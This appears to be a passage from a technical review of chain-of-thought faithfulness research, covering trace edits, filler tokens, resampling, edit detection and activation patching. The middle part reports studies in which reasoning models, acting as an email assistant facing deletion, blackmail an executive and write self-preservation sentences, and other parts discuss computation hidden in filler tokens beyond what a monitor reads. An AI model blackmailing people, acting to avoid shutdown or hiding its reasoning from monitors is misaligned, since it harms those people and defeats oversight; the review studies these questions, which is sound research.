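After an experimenter changes 604 to 704 in the trace for 204 + 443, the model may continue with "604 + 40 = 644", as though the altered line were not there. It may instead write that 704 should be 604, or carry the error forward and write "704 + 40 = 744". The first two responses both lead to 647, so they can't be distinguished by the final answer alone, even though a model that writes a correction has clearly processed the altered step.

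In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) sorted continuations into these three groups. They took 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three steps. In traces for GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, they changed a number or an operation. For MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false claim, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. They placed the error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, cut off the rest, and had the model continue. Another language model then classified the 21,238 continuations.

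| Task set | Gemma's accuracy (%) | Carried the error forward (%) | Corrected it (%) | Ignored it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 94.5 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 36.3 | 41.5 |
| BBH | 57.9 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 37.4 |

Gemma carried errors forward more often on the task sets it found harder. Llama-3.1-8B, which was less accurate on all three sets, did so in 12.4, 62.8 and 65.5 percent of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in only 5.1, 2.7 and 16.8 percent, even though it answered just 20.2 percent of the BBH questions correctly. Jia and Mu attribute this to self-checking learned in reasoning training, but caution that selecting longer traces distorts the mix of questions for this model.

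Whether the classifying model labeled a continuation as ignoring the error or correcting it depended on the classifier's instructions. Among continuations that did not carry the error forward, the share labeled "ignored" ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 percent across four versions of the instructions. If the tested model writes the right number in the next line, readers cannot tell from the text whether it skipped the altered step or silently repaired it. Two human annotators using one fixed definition agreed on 97.4 percent of 500 continuations and found that the original labels overcounted corrections.

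The annotators agreed in every case on whether the model had carried the error forward. But in a random sample, they lowered one of the main numbers, the share of errors carried forward on BBH, from the 44 percent given by the paper's labels to 24 percent, mostly because automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15 and 0 percent, so the order of the three task sets stays the same, but the differences are smaller.

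Because the task sets differ in more than difficulty, Jia and Mu also inserted false verbal claims into GSM8K traces and wrong numbers into traces from a multistep arithmetic task in BBH. Gemma carried forward 6.5 percent of these verbal claims and 64.5 percent of these wrong numbers. In a regression over all the data, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. This overstates the role of difficulty, because the regression uses the task sets as its difficulty levels and so counts every other difference between them as difficulty. The kind of error mattered a great deal in the multistep arithmetic task, where Gemma carried forward only 18.6 percent of the false verbal claims.

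Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because all 29 in the experiment share one format and one set of false claims. The rate runs from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts. The error's position has a smaller effect. Across all three task sets, Gemma carried forward 33.5 percent of early errors and 22.5 percent of late ones, partly because more steps follow an early error and can build on it.

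Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring is difficult on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the trace has little influence on the answer, so an error in the trace may be a false alarm. On hard tasks, the model tends to follow a bad step to the end, so a monitor has to act before the model commits to it. This second problem is less serious if the monitor reads the complete trace before anyone uses the answer, because it would still see the bad step.

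### Edits that imply one right answer

Free-form traces rarely determine what the answer should be after an edit. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having models fill in a structure from which a fixed rule computes the decision. In one of its four tasks, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true items, so flipping an item implies exactly one new grade. In another, the model lists the values of the variables in a short Python function line by line before it predicts the output.

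They first measured how often a model's decision followed from its own structure. They then edited the structure, asked for a new decision, and counted the cases in which the decision followed from the structure both before and after the edit. In a fact-checking task, the average over twelve models fell from about 0.72 before the edit to 0.49 on this stricter count. The largest drop, from 0.74 to 0.16, was on the Python task with Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family fell from 0.26 to 0.13. A model that can work out a short function's output from the code has little need to rely on an altered list of values.

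The chemistry task shows the opposite relation to scale. Accuracy on this task was only 0.27 without a rubric, so models could not easily work out the grade another way. The strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points after an edit.

Somov and colleagues corrected the model's structure when it contained an error and introduced an error when it was correct. Most models followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections. The difference was clear for chemistry grading and a task about tables, but less consistent for fact-checking. If a model rejected edits because it could tell they were wrong, as in nostalgebraist's defense of the person who finishes the sentence with "French", we would expect it to follow the corrections more often than the errors.

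Part of the explanation may be that the two edits apply to different questions. A correction is possible only where the model got the structure wrong, and these questions are presumably harder for the model. It may also have trouble computing the decision on them, whatever structure it has. A correction also contradicts the structure the model derived from the question, just as an introduced error does on other questions.

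Somov and colleagues also let models pass the structure to an external tool that computed the decision, so that the models did not have to do the final calculation themselves. In most cases the loss after an edit then fell below 0.03. The researchers infer that much of the original loss came from trouble with the calculation, except on the Python task, where they think large models had bypassed the list. The control cannot really separate these two explanations, because a model that only has to copy a structure into a tool call no longer needs to calculate or has the chance to answer from the question.

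Telling models to treat the structure as the ultimate truth helped little. The instruction raised Qwen3-8B's stricter score from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edited structure raised the chemistry score to 0.73, while the fact-checking score was 0.29.

### One step, with its context intact and disrupted

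A step may look irrelevant only because the steps around it contain the same information. If a trace computes a result and then checks it, changing the check alone will rarely change the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore tested each step twice. They altered the numbers in a step $s$ by small random amounts to get $s'$, first with the preceding steps $C$ intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered as well, which gives $C'$. With $y^*$ for the model's answer after the complete trace, they computed

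$$\text{necessity} = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

and took the average of the two absolute values as the step's "True-Thinking Score". The two terms are versions of the loss and the gain for a single step, except that the question stays complete throughout. A redundant check would score low on necessity, but it could score high on sufficiency if the model relies on it once the earlier steps are wrong. In one of their examples the model ignores a correct check of this kind and gives the wrong answer that follows from the altered steps.

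The two measures often disagreed about the same step, and most steps had little effect by either measure. Zhao and colleagues call steps that scored at or below 0.005 decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these made up about 35 percent of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 60 percent of those of Qwen3.6-35B.

The test does not fully support that label. The experimenters ask for the answer immediately after the step, as in early answering. Near the start of a long solution, the model may be unable to give the final answer whether or not the step is right. Both differences are then close to zero, even if everything later depends on that step. Later steps score higher on average, which fits this explanation. The score does still identify steps the model can do without. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps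 from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, accuracy largely held, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Zhao and colleagues also found that they could make a model use a step that had not affected its answer. They altered such a step and added to its hidden states the average difference between those of high-scoring and low-scoring steps. In a 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, this made 55 percent of the correct answers on one set of competition problems wrong, compared with 4 percent for a random vector. Jia and Mu had much less success with steering Gemma. Their strongest setting changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the model had carried an error forward, and no setting changed more than 8.3 percent of the cases in which it had not carried one forward. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues add the vector to the tokens of the step itself, whereas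 Jia and Mu add it as the model writes its continuation.

### Replacing the words with filler

The fourth test in the 2023 paper replaces the trace with a row of dots. Every extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, so a trace could help by allowing more computation, whatever its words are. Lanham and colleagues tried rows of dots up to as long as the longest trace for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why traces help.

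Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can learn to use filler dots to compute. They trained a small one, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list of short digit sequences contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of ten. With twelve sequences, the model was always right when dots came before its answer. Without dots it reached 66 percent, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

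The dots help because the problem splits into independent parts. At each dot, one layer can add a different pair of sequences, and the next layer can search the list for a third that completes the sum. At the answer token, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Dots cannot help in this way with a long series of dependent steps, because such a series has to pass results through the written tokens, and a dot is the same whatever the last result was.

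The model also needed a special kind of training data. It learned to use dots when half of its examples had dots and the other half spelled out the sums of all pairs. When trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71 percent on a longer version of the problem, no better than without them. When the written examples instead solved the problem in steps that each depended on the one before, the skill did not carry over to dots. Human reasoning in ordinary text mostly resembles these step-by-step examples, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

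The 2023 result therefore applies to one model and eight tasks, not to transformers in general. It may reflect the model's training, or the questions may not have split into independent parts.

Some recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. Five worked examples, which also contained filler, came before each question. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to about 72 percent. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues also report earlier tests by Ryan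 Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts.

The effect of filler varies between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports results for thirteen models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus gained the most, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task.

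The effect of filler also varies between tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests how well frontier models do without a reasoning trace, finds practically no effect of filler across a range of benchmarks, although repeating the question helps GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models somewhat. This result is compatible with large gains on equations and fact lookups if few of the benchmarks contain problems that filler helps with. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points for smaller open models on MMLU and ARC, two of the benchmarks that Lanham and colleagues used. The best type of filler differed between tasks even for the same model, and large amounts of one type sharply lowered accuracy in most models. Some of the gain may therefore come from the change in the prompt's format rather than from extra computation.

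Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence that some of the computation happens at the dots. They took 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to two different facts, ran both questions in each pair with the same row of dots, and copied the model's activations at the dots from one run into the other. The answer to the question the activations came from rose from a median rank of about 96 among the model's predictions to about 11, and it became the output in 13 percent of the pairs.

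Filler can therefore be an imperfect way to remove a trace. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept almost all its answers on ARC Easy when they replaced traces with dots, but the dots preserved the token positions that the words had occupied. Comparing this result with one from deleting the trace would show whether those positions mattered.

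## Edits the model would not have written, and resampling instead

Experimenters who insert a mistake into a reasoning trace usually insert a sentence that the model would be very unlikely to write at that point. Researchers call such an edit off-policy, where "policy" means the model's own probabilities for what comes next. The objection is that a model's reaction to an inserted sentence may reveal little about how it uses its own sentences. The trace will look less important than it is if the model disregards the inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and more important than it is if that sentence disrupts the rest of the output.

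A model processes the tokens it sampled and the tokens an experimenter typed in the same way, so the same tokens in the same context produce the same hidden states and predictions. Whether an edit is off-policy therefore depends on its text, particularly on how unlikely the model was to generate it after the preceding text.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models do respond to this improbability. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written itself than on other text. When five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect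 to an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was, which changes how certain the model is about the next one.

They tested whole chat answers, so the effect of altering one step in a reasoning trace could be much smaller. But if the altered step makes the model less certain, its answers will vary more, and an edit test would count some of that variation as an effect of what the step states.

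### Cutting the trace and letting the model continue

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoid foreign text by having the model write the replacement itself. They start from an idea in the earlier *Thought Anchors*, that a trace is only one sample from the many that the model could have written for the same question. To measure the effect of one sentence, they follow four steps:

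1. Keep the trace up to that sentence and delete the rest, including the sentence.
2. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
3. Set aside the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning.
4. Compare the remaining answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays in place.

For the third step, a separate model converts each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning, and the researchers compare the vectors. For the fourth they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

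$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the answers with $S_i$ and $T_i$ respectively. The sign $\not\approx$ means the two sentences differ in meaning.

After a sentence is deleted and the trace is resampled from that point, the model may write the same content a few sentences later. The deleted sentence would then look unimportant even if its content decides the answer. Macar and colleagues therefore find the later sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. A sentence's resilience is the number of times its content returns before a resampled trace omits it entirely.

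Suppose, in an invented example, that the fifth sentence of a trace is "I must avoid being shut down" and that a similarity above 0.70 counts as a return:

| Resampled from | Closest sentence in the new text | Similarity | Resilience so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 5 | Sentence 9: "Staying active is my priority" | 0.83 | 1 |
| Sentence 9 | Sentence 14: "I can't let them switch me off" | 0.76 | 2 |
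| Sentence 14 | Sentence 16: "The board meets until late" | 0.31 | 2 (stop) |

The resilience is 2. Macar and colleagues then calculate importance again, using only continuations in which the content never returns.

### Whether a stated motive leads to blackmail

They applied both measures to a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive will have the model wiped at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some traces contain sentences that appear to state the motive, such as "My primary goal is survival".

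These self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance was negligible, at about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, each occurring about half the time, these values would mean a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat to expose the affair, scored higher. All categories scored about the same until the researchers excluded continuations in which the content returned.

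The high score for plans may partly reflect selection. A model that never writes down a plan to send a threat presumably seldom sends one, so selecting continuations without a plan also selects runs without blackmail. Such selection is more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide it, so it does not easily explain the low score for self-preservation. The researchers also inserted both off-policy and resampled self-preservation sentences directly, and the blackmail rate barely changed.

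Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are more like after-the-fact justifications. They do not claim the models lacked a drive to preserve themselves. The emails already mention the shutdown, and a model could respond to it without writing a sentence about survival.

### Foreign and resampled sentences compared

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter a model from blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model's traces or the same model's traces in other contexts. For the resampled version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

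Off-policy sentences had effects close to zero on how often the models blackmailed someone or exposed private information. Resampled sentences had larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behavior altogether. The researchers also classified how the text changed immediately after each insertion, and repeated this on competition math problems:

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing: ignored (%) | Whistleblowing: plan changed (%) | Math: ignored (%) | Math: plan changed (%) |
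|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan. For blackmail, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones but had a much larger effect on the final behavior. Many off-policy sentences therefore seem to have redirected the next few lines without a lasting effect.

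On math problems, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. The objection to off-policy edits may therefore be weaker for math problems, which many of the text-edit experiments use.

The comparison also does not separate how probable a sentence is from how well it fits its context. In one trace, the model speculates that the executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", refers to this idea, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These too had less effect than resampled sentences, which suggests that high probability alone is not enough to match the effect of resampling.

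By contrast, in a separate set of experiments on steering models' behavior, which included a blackmail task with DeepSeek R1, stock sentences inserted at random points worked best on most of five tasks, and resampling had little effect. But the experimenters resampled only until certain words, such as "leverage", disappeared, and accepted whatever the model wrote instead, whereas Macar and colleagues selected replacements that expressed a particular thought. A model that is already planning blackmail can easily continue with the same plan without using the word "leverage".

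### Whether models notice an edit

An edit test could also fail because the model recognizes the tampering and changes its behavior. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used graduate-level science questions, exam questions from many subjects and 30 competition math problems. They altered half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

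Without a warning that someone might have changed the trace, the models did no better than chance at detecting changes. With a warning, their accuracy was generally only modestly above 50 percent, and often not statistically significantly so. This was true even when the second half of the trace was missing or the whole trace came from another model. Results were similar when the models received an altered first half, continued the reasoning and then reported whether anything looked modified.

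The models also detected changes to other models' traces about as well as changes to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognize odd reasoning in general, rather than departures from their own style.

In a harder test, the models were told that one step had changed and had to locate it. On the exam questions, accuracy at locating an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest ranged from 42.5 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 89.5 percent for Qwen3-235B, but accuracy for paraphrased or deleted steps was in the low single digits. When the researchers inserted a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, detection of whether there had been a change fell below 50 percent. Most edits in faithfulness tests are closer to this kind of sentence than to one about the rainforest, so these models would probably not detect them.

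Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found better detection in Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions where its preference was stable. They then inserted reasoning in favor of the other option, let the model continue, and asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. The model flagged about 35 percent of the altered reasoning and none of the unaltered text. It flagged 95 percent of the altered reasoning with the strongest prompting they tried. For closed models that do not accept partial reasoning, the researchers imitated a reasoning block in the visible reply, which may have made the text easier to flag.

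Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6 percent of cases. In about half of these, it later identified the text as its own. Across all eight models in the main experiment, detecting the insertion and moving away from it were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). A writing style unlike the model's own mainly affected whether it flagged the text, while a conflict with its preference mainly affected whether it moved away from the inserted position. Low detection rates therefore do not make the edit test valid, because a model can reject an inserted step without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

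### Recovery and what it does to the score

Reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on math, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They altered each trace at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and sampled eight continuations from each point. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

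They used seven interventions. The last column of the table gives the median change in trace length over nine models, calculated from their results and excluding the inserted text:

| Type | Intervention | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A correct step written by another model | +6 |
| Benign | A paraphrase of the whole trace so far | −37 |
| Neutral | Random characters within a step | +18 |
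| Neutral | A paragraph from Wikipedia | +158 |
| Adversarial | A wrong reasoning step | +16 |
| Adversarial | A false mathematical fact | +20 |
| Adversarial | The start of reasoning about another topic | +35 |

The averages are much higher, partly because Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least 330 percent more after every intervention, even when the intervention was a correct step. Such a uniform increase suggests that something other than the edit's content lengthened its traces.

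Most models recovered almost completely from most interventions. On the logic problems, when the researchers inserted one wrong step 30 percent of the way through the reasoning, eight of the nine models were right at least 94 percent of the time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time. With five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, the eight larger models scored between 85 and 99 percent, and the smallest scored 46 percent.

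After most edits, the models expressed more doubt than usual, with phrases such as "Wait, no", and returned to their normal level within about five sentences. But after a paraphrase, only about 8 percent of sentences expressed doubt, compared with about 15 percent normally, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. This complicates the paraphrase test for hidden codes, since a model may lose accuracy after a paraphrase simply because it continues in a more confident style and checks less.

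Doubt probably only partly explains recovery. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised robustness by less than one percentage point. Adding it after an early switch to another topic raised robustness by 20.5 points.

As with GPT-4's corrections of altered math traces, recovery lowers the score on a text-edit test whether or not the model used its original trace. Suppose that without correction an altered step would change the answer on a share $u$ of problems, and that the model corrects the step in a share $r$ of those cases. The test then finds a changed answer on a share

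$$\text{score} = u(1-r)$$

In a hypothetical example, a score of 0.05 could come from a model that uses the step on every problem but corrects 95 percent of the errors, or from one that uses it on only 5 percent of problems and never corrects an error. The recovery rates are ambiguous in the same way.

The longer traces and added doubt suggest that the models at least processed the inserted text and often repaired the damage in writing. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that recovery depends mainly on the model that continues the trace. When QwQ-32B took over traces begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was robust on 97.1 percent of problems. When the small model took over QwQ-32B's traces, it was robust on 67.1 percent, only slightly above its 65.3 percent on its own traces. For a step near the end of a trace, an experimenter could reduce the ambiguity by asking for the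 answer immediately, as in the early-answering test.

### Where resampling helps and where it does not

Resampling works well for influences that build up over many sentences. Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint made a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first sentence of this trace under the question with the hint removed, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time. This measures the hint's indirect effect at each point in the trace. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, not at any one sentence, so changing a single sentence could easily miss the hint's influence.

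Resampling works less well when the model would write a step the same way every time. In the trace for 204 + 443, the model would presumably write 604 after "204 + 400 =" in practically every sample, leaving almost no different results to compare. Even if it occasionally wrote 704, a measure of similarity in meaning might treat the two lines as the same and discard that sample.

Resampling also cannot isolate one fact. When the model replaces a sentence about ethics, it may write about the emails in one continuation and propose a new plan in another. Averaging over these alternatives, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one, shows how much it matters that the model wrote the original sentence rather than an alternative. But the change doesn't imply a single counterfactual answer, so flip-to-target scoring is not possible. The edit from 604 to 704 does imply one, even though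 the model would almost never have written the edited line.

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation is the amount of computation required. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 150 sentences needs 15,000 continuations, and more if a sentence's content keeps returning. In an experiment on résumé screening, they reduced the computation by resampling only once from each sentence in 500 traces per version of a résumé and pooling sentences with similar meanings. Sentences such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of favorable decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. Pooling gives the average effect of a type of sentence, so it cannot show whether a particular sentence mattered in a particular trace.

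## Patching that removes reasoning states and measures the loss

An experimenter can remove a trace without changing its words by overwriting the hidden states at its tokens with states from a run that had no trace. If the answer depends on the information in those states, it should become less likely. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) turns this test into a score. The revised version, *Bypassing the Rationale*, covers more models, draws more cautious conclusions, and names the score the CoT Mediation Index. The test measures loss because the correct question stays in place while the trace states change.

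### From two drops to one score

Each problem has two prompts, one with a trace between the question and the answer and one without. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt without a trace and save its hidden states.
2. Run the prompt with the trace and record the log-probability of a fixed reference answer.
3. Run it again, overwriting the states at the trace tokens at one layer, and record how far the log-probability falls.
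4. Do the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the trace, as a control, and average over several random choices.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps at every layer.

With $d$ for the drop from patching the trace and $c$ for the drop from the control, the index is

$$\text{index} = \frac{\max(d - c,\ 0)}{\max(\epsilon,\ d + c)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Each drop also has a floor of zero, so a patch that makes the answer more likely counts as having no effect. The "bypass score" is one minus the index.

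If patching the trace lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.8 and patching the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. If both lower it by 0.8, the index is 0 and the bypass score is 1, even though the answer has lost more than half its probability. The control accounts for models that react badly to any patch, and for those models an index of 0 means only that the test does not distinguish the trace from other text.

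Because the index is a ratio, drops of 0.008 and 0.002 also give 0.6. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set very small effects to zero for this reason, but above that threshold the index does not measure how much the answer changed. It reaches 1 whenever the control has no effect, even if patching the trace has only a small one. The floors also hide cases where the trace makes the answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of Qwen-3-32B's traces did this to a hinted answer, and such a trace would score zero here, as if the model had not used it.

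### Aligning runs of different length

A prompt with a trace is longer than one without, so the experimenter has to decide which state replaces which. The revised paper's appendix specifies the same layer and the same token index. One of the arithmetic prompts asks for (23 + 17) × 3, works out 40 and then 120, and ends with "Final answer: 120". The version without a trace goes directly from the question to that last line. If each word, number or sign is one token, the two prompts line up like this:

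| Position after the question | Prompt with trace | Prompt without trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let's | Final |
| 2 | think | answer |
| 3 | step | : |
| 4 | by | 120 |
| 5 onward | step and compute carefully. 23 + 17 = 40 … | (the prompt has ended) |

With this alignment, the patch overwrites the opening phrase but not the sums, which have no counterpart to replace them. The state copied to "by" comes from the token "120", so the patch inserts the answer into the reasoning it is supposed to remove. A small drop would then be weak evidence about whether the model used the sums.

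Matching by index is safe when the shared text begins at the same place in both runs. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, and its appendix reports checking that the user's text starts at the same index in both modes for all 541 prompts. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) describes matching tokens by content when runs differ in length, and never patching the extra tokens. Neither method provides a replacement for a reasoning trace, because the shorter run has no corresponding text.

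The presence of the answer in both prompts may also have distorted the measured output. When asked which country has Paris as its capital, with a trace that named France, the model gave "France" a log-probability of −12.3, or about 1 in 220,000. Even a small model should give this answer a probability close to 1. The experiment may have measured the probability of the model writing "France" a second time, after a prompt that already ended with it. A mismatch in spacing could have a similar effect. In either case, the measured drops would be in the probability of an output that the model would almost never produce.

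### What the experiments found

The first version tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on eight short problems with prewritten traces. Some traces were deliberately wrong, and for those the reference answer was the wrong answer that the trace supported.

| Problems | Mean index over layers |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct trace | 0.080 and 0.000 |
| Arithmetic, wrong trace | 0.125 |
| Logic, correct trace | 0.367 and 0.000 |
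| Logic, wrong trace | 0.564 |
| Factual question, correct trace | 0.000 |
| Factual question, wrong trace | 0.000 |

The eight values average 0.142, but the paper's text gives a mean of 0.166. The text also gives a maximum of 0.375, which is below the highest value in the table.

In the revised version, the mean index was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. These scores give little support to the conclusion in *Bypassing the Rationale* that models tuned for reasoning tend to show stronger mediation than larger models without such tuning. Phi-mini-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, scored higher than Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which is tuned for reasoning, and Qwen3-4B scored zero even though it has a built-in thinking mode.

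The results table also has identical rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B. Two models of different sizes from different companies are very unlikely to match on every figure, so at least one row is probably a mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, small differences between models in this table deserve little weight.

The figures cover 20 StrategyQA prompts, whose "reasoning" consists of facts supplied with the dataset rather than text the models wrote. In the first version's StrategyQA tests, the index peaked in layers 0 to 2 of DialoGPT-large, an older Microsoft chat model with about 800 million parameters, and in layers 18 to 24 of the small Qwen model. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that small models take in the reasoning in late layers and larger models in early ones. But the two models also differ in design, training and tokenization, so comparing them cannot show that size is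 the cause. The researchers note that their threshold may have erased weak effects in Qwen's early layers.

For TruthfulQA, they replaced the states with noise and scored one true and one false answer to each of ten questions. All 20 values were below 0.01. They took this as evidence that the reasoning was decorative, but the prompts contain no rationale, so there was no reasoning to remove and scores near zero should be expected.

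The revised version adds 20 GSM8K problems, tested on DialoGPT-large. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarizes the results as showing stronger and more structured mediation on computationally heavier problems, which would be expected if models need written steps mainly for hard problems. However, DialoGPT-large presumably could not solve grade-school math problems by itself, so an effect there would show only that it responds to a solution in its prompt, not that it reasons through one.

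### Why late layers often show nothing

Suppose a 24-layer model relies entirely on its trace for 204 + 443. At the last token before the answer, attention in layer 14 copies 647 from the end of the trace, and no other layer reads the trace. Attention in layer 14 uses the states that layer 13 produced, so only a patch after one of the first 13 layers can remove 647 before it is copied. Even if every successful patch scored 1, the mean index would be 13/24, or about 0.54. If the copying happened in layer 3, only two patches would be early enough, and the mean would be about 0.08, even though the model would still rely entirely on the trace.

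*Bypassing the Rationale* concedes that a low index may mean that information had already left the reasoning positions at earlier layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, whose flip-to-target tests include Qwen3-4B, likewise observe that later layers at a stated step stop mattering once the continuation has used the step. A model that ignores its trace and one that has finished reading it would therefore both produce a null result at a late layer. Null results at early layers are more informative if the patch actually replaces the trace.

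The first version's data show that averaging over layers can hide high values in individual spans. The index reached 1.0 in at least one span of layers for two of the logic problems and for both arithmetic problems with nonzero means, including the one whose mean was 0.080. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call such spans "reasoning windows" and say that a low mean does not imply that the trace contributed nothing. A peak of 1.0 doesn't prove a large contribution either, since it requires only that the control had no effect in that span.

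Late layers cause the opposite problem when the patch is at the token that produces the answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* leaves out the final layer because replacing the answer token's state there comes close to reading out the other run's answer.

The control can also lower the index of a model that uses its trace. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a token's state depends only on the text up to that token, so the two runs have identical states throughout the question and swapping them has no effect. Any drop in the control must come from the tokens after the question, mainly the line that introduces the answer. The states of those tokens may already contain information from the trace, which overwriting would destroy. The index would subtract this loss as if it were general fragility.

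The two versions of the paper draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. The first describes answers as "often causally independent of the CoT content" and proposes a "bypass circuit" that computes them separately. The revised version's abstract reports bypass regimes in which the index is near zero, and says that faithfulness "varies substantially across models and tasks". It says only that mediation tends to be weaker in larger untuned models, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites the work as showing that such models "bypass their own traces". The experiments support the narrower claim that patching the marked positions, one layer at a time, lowered the answer's probability no more than the control did.

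### Choices that change a patching score

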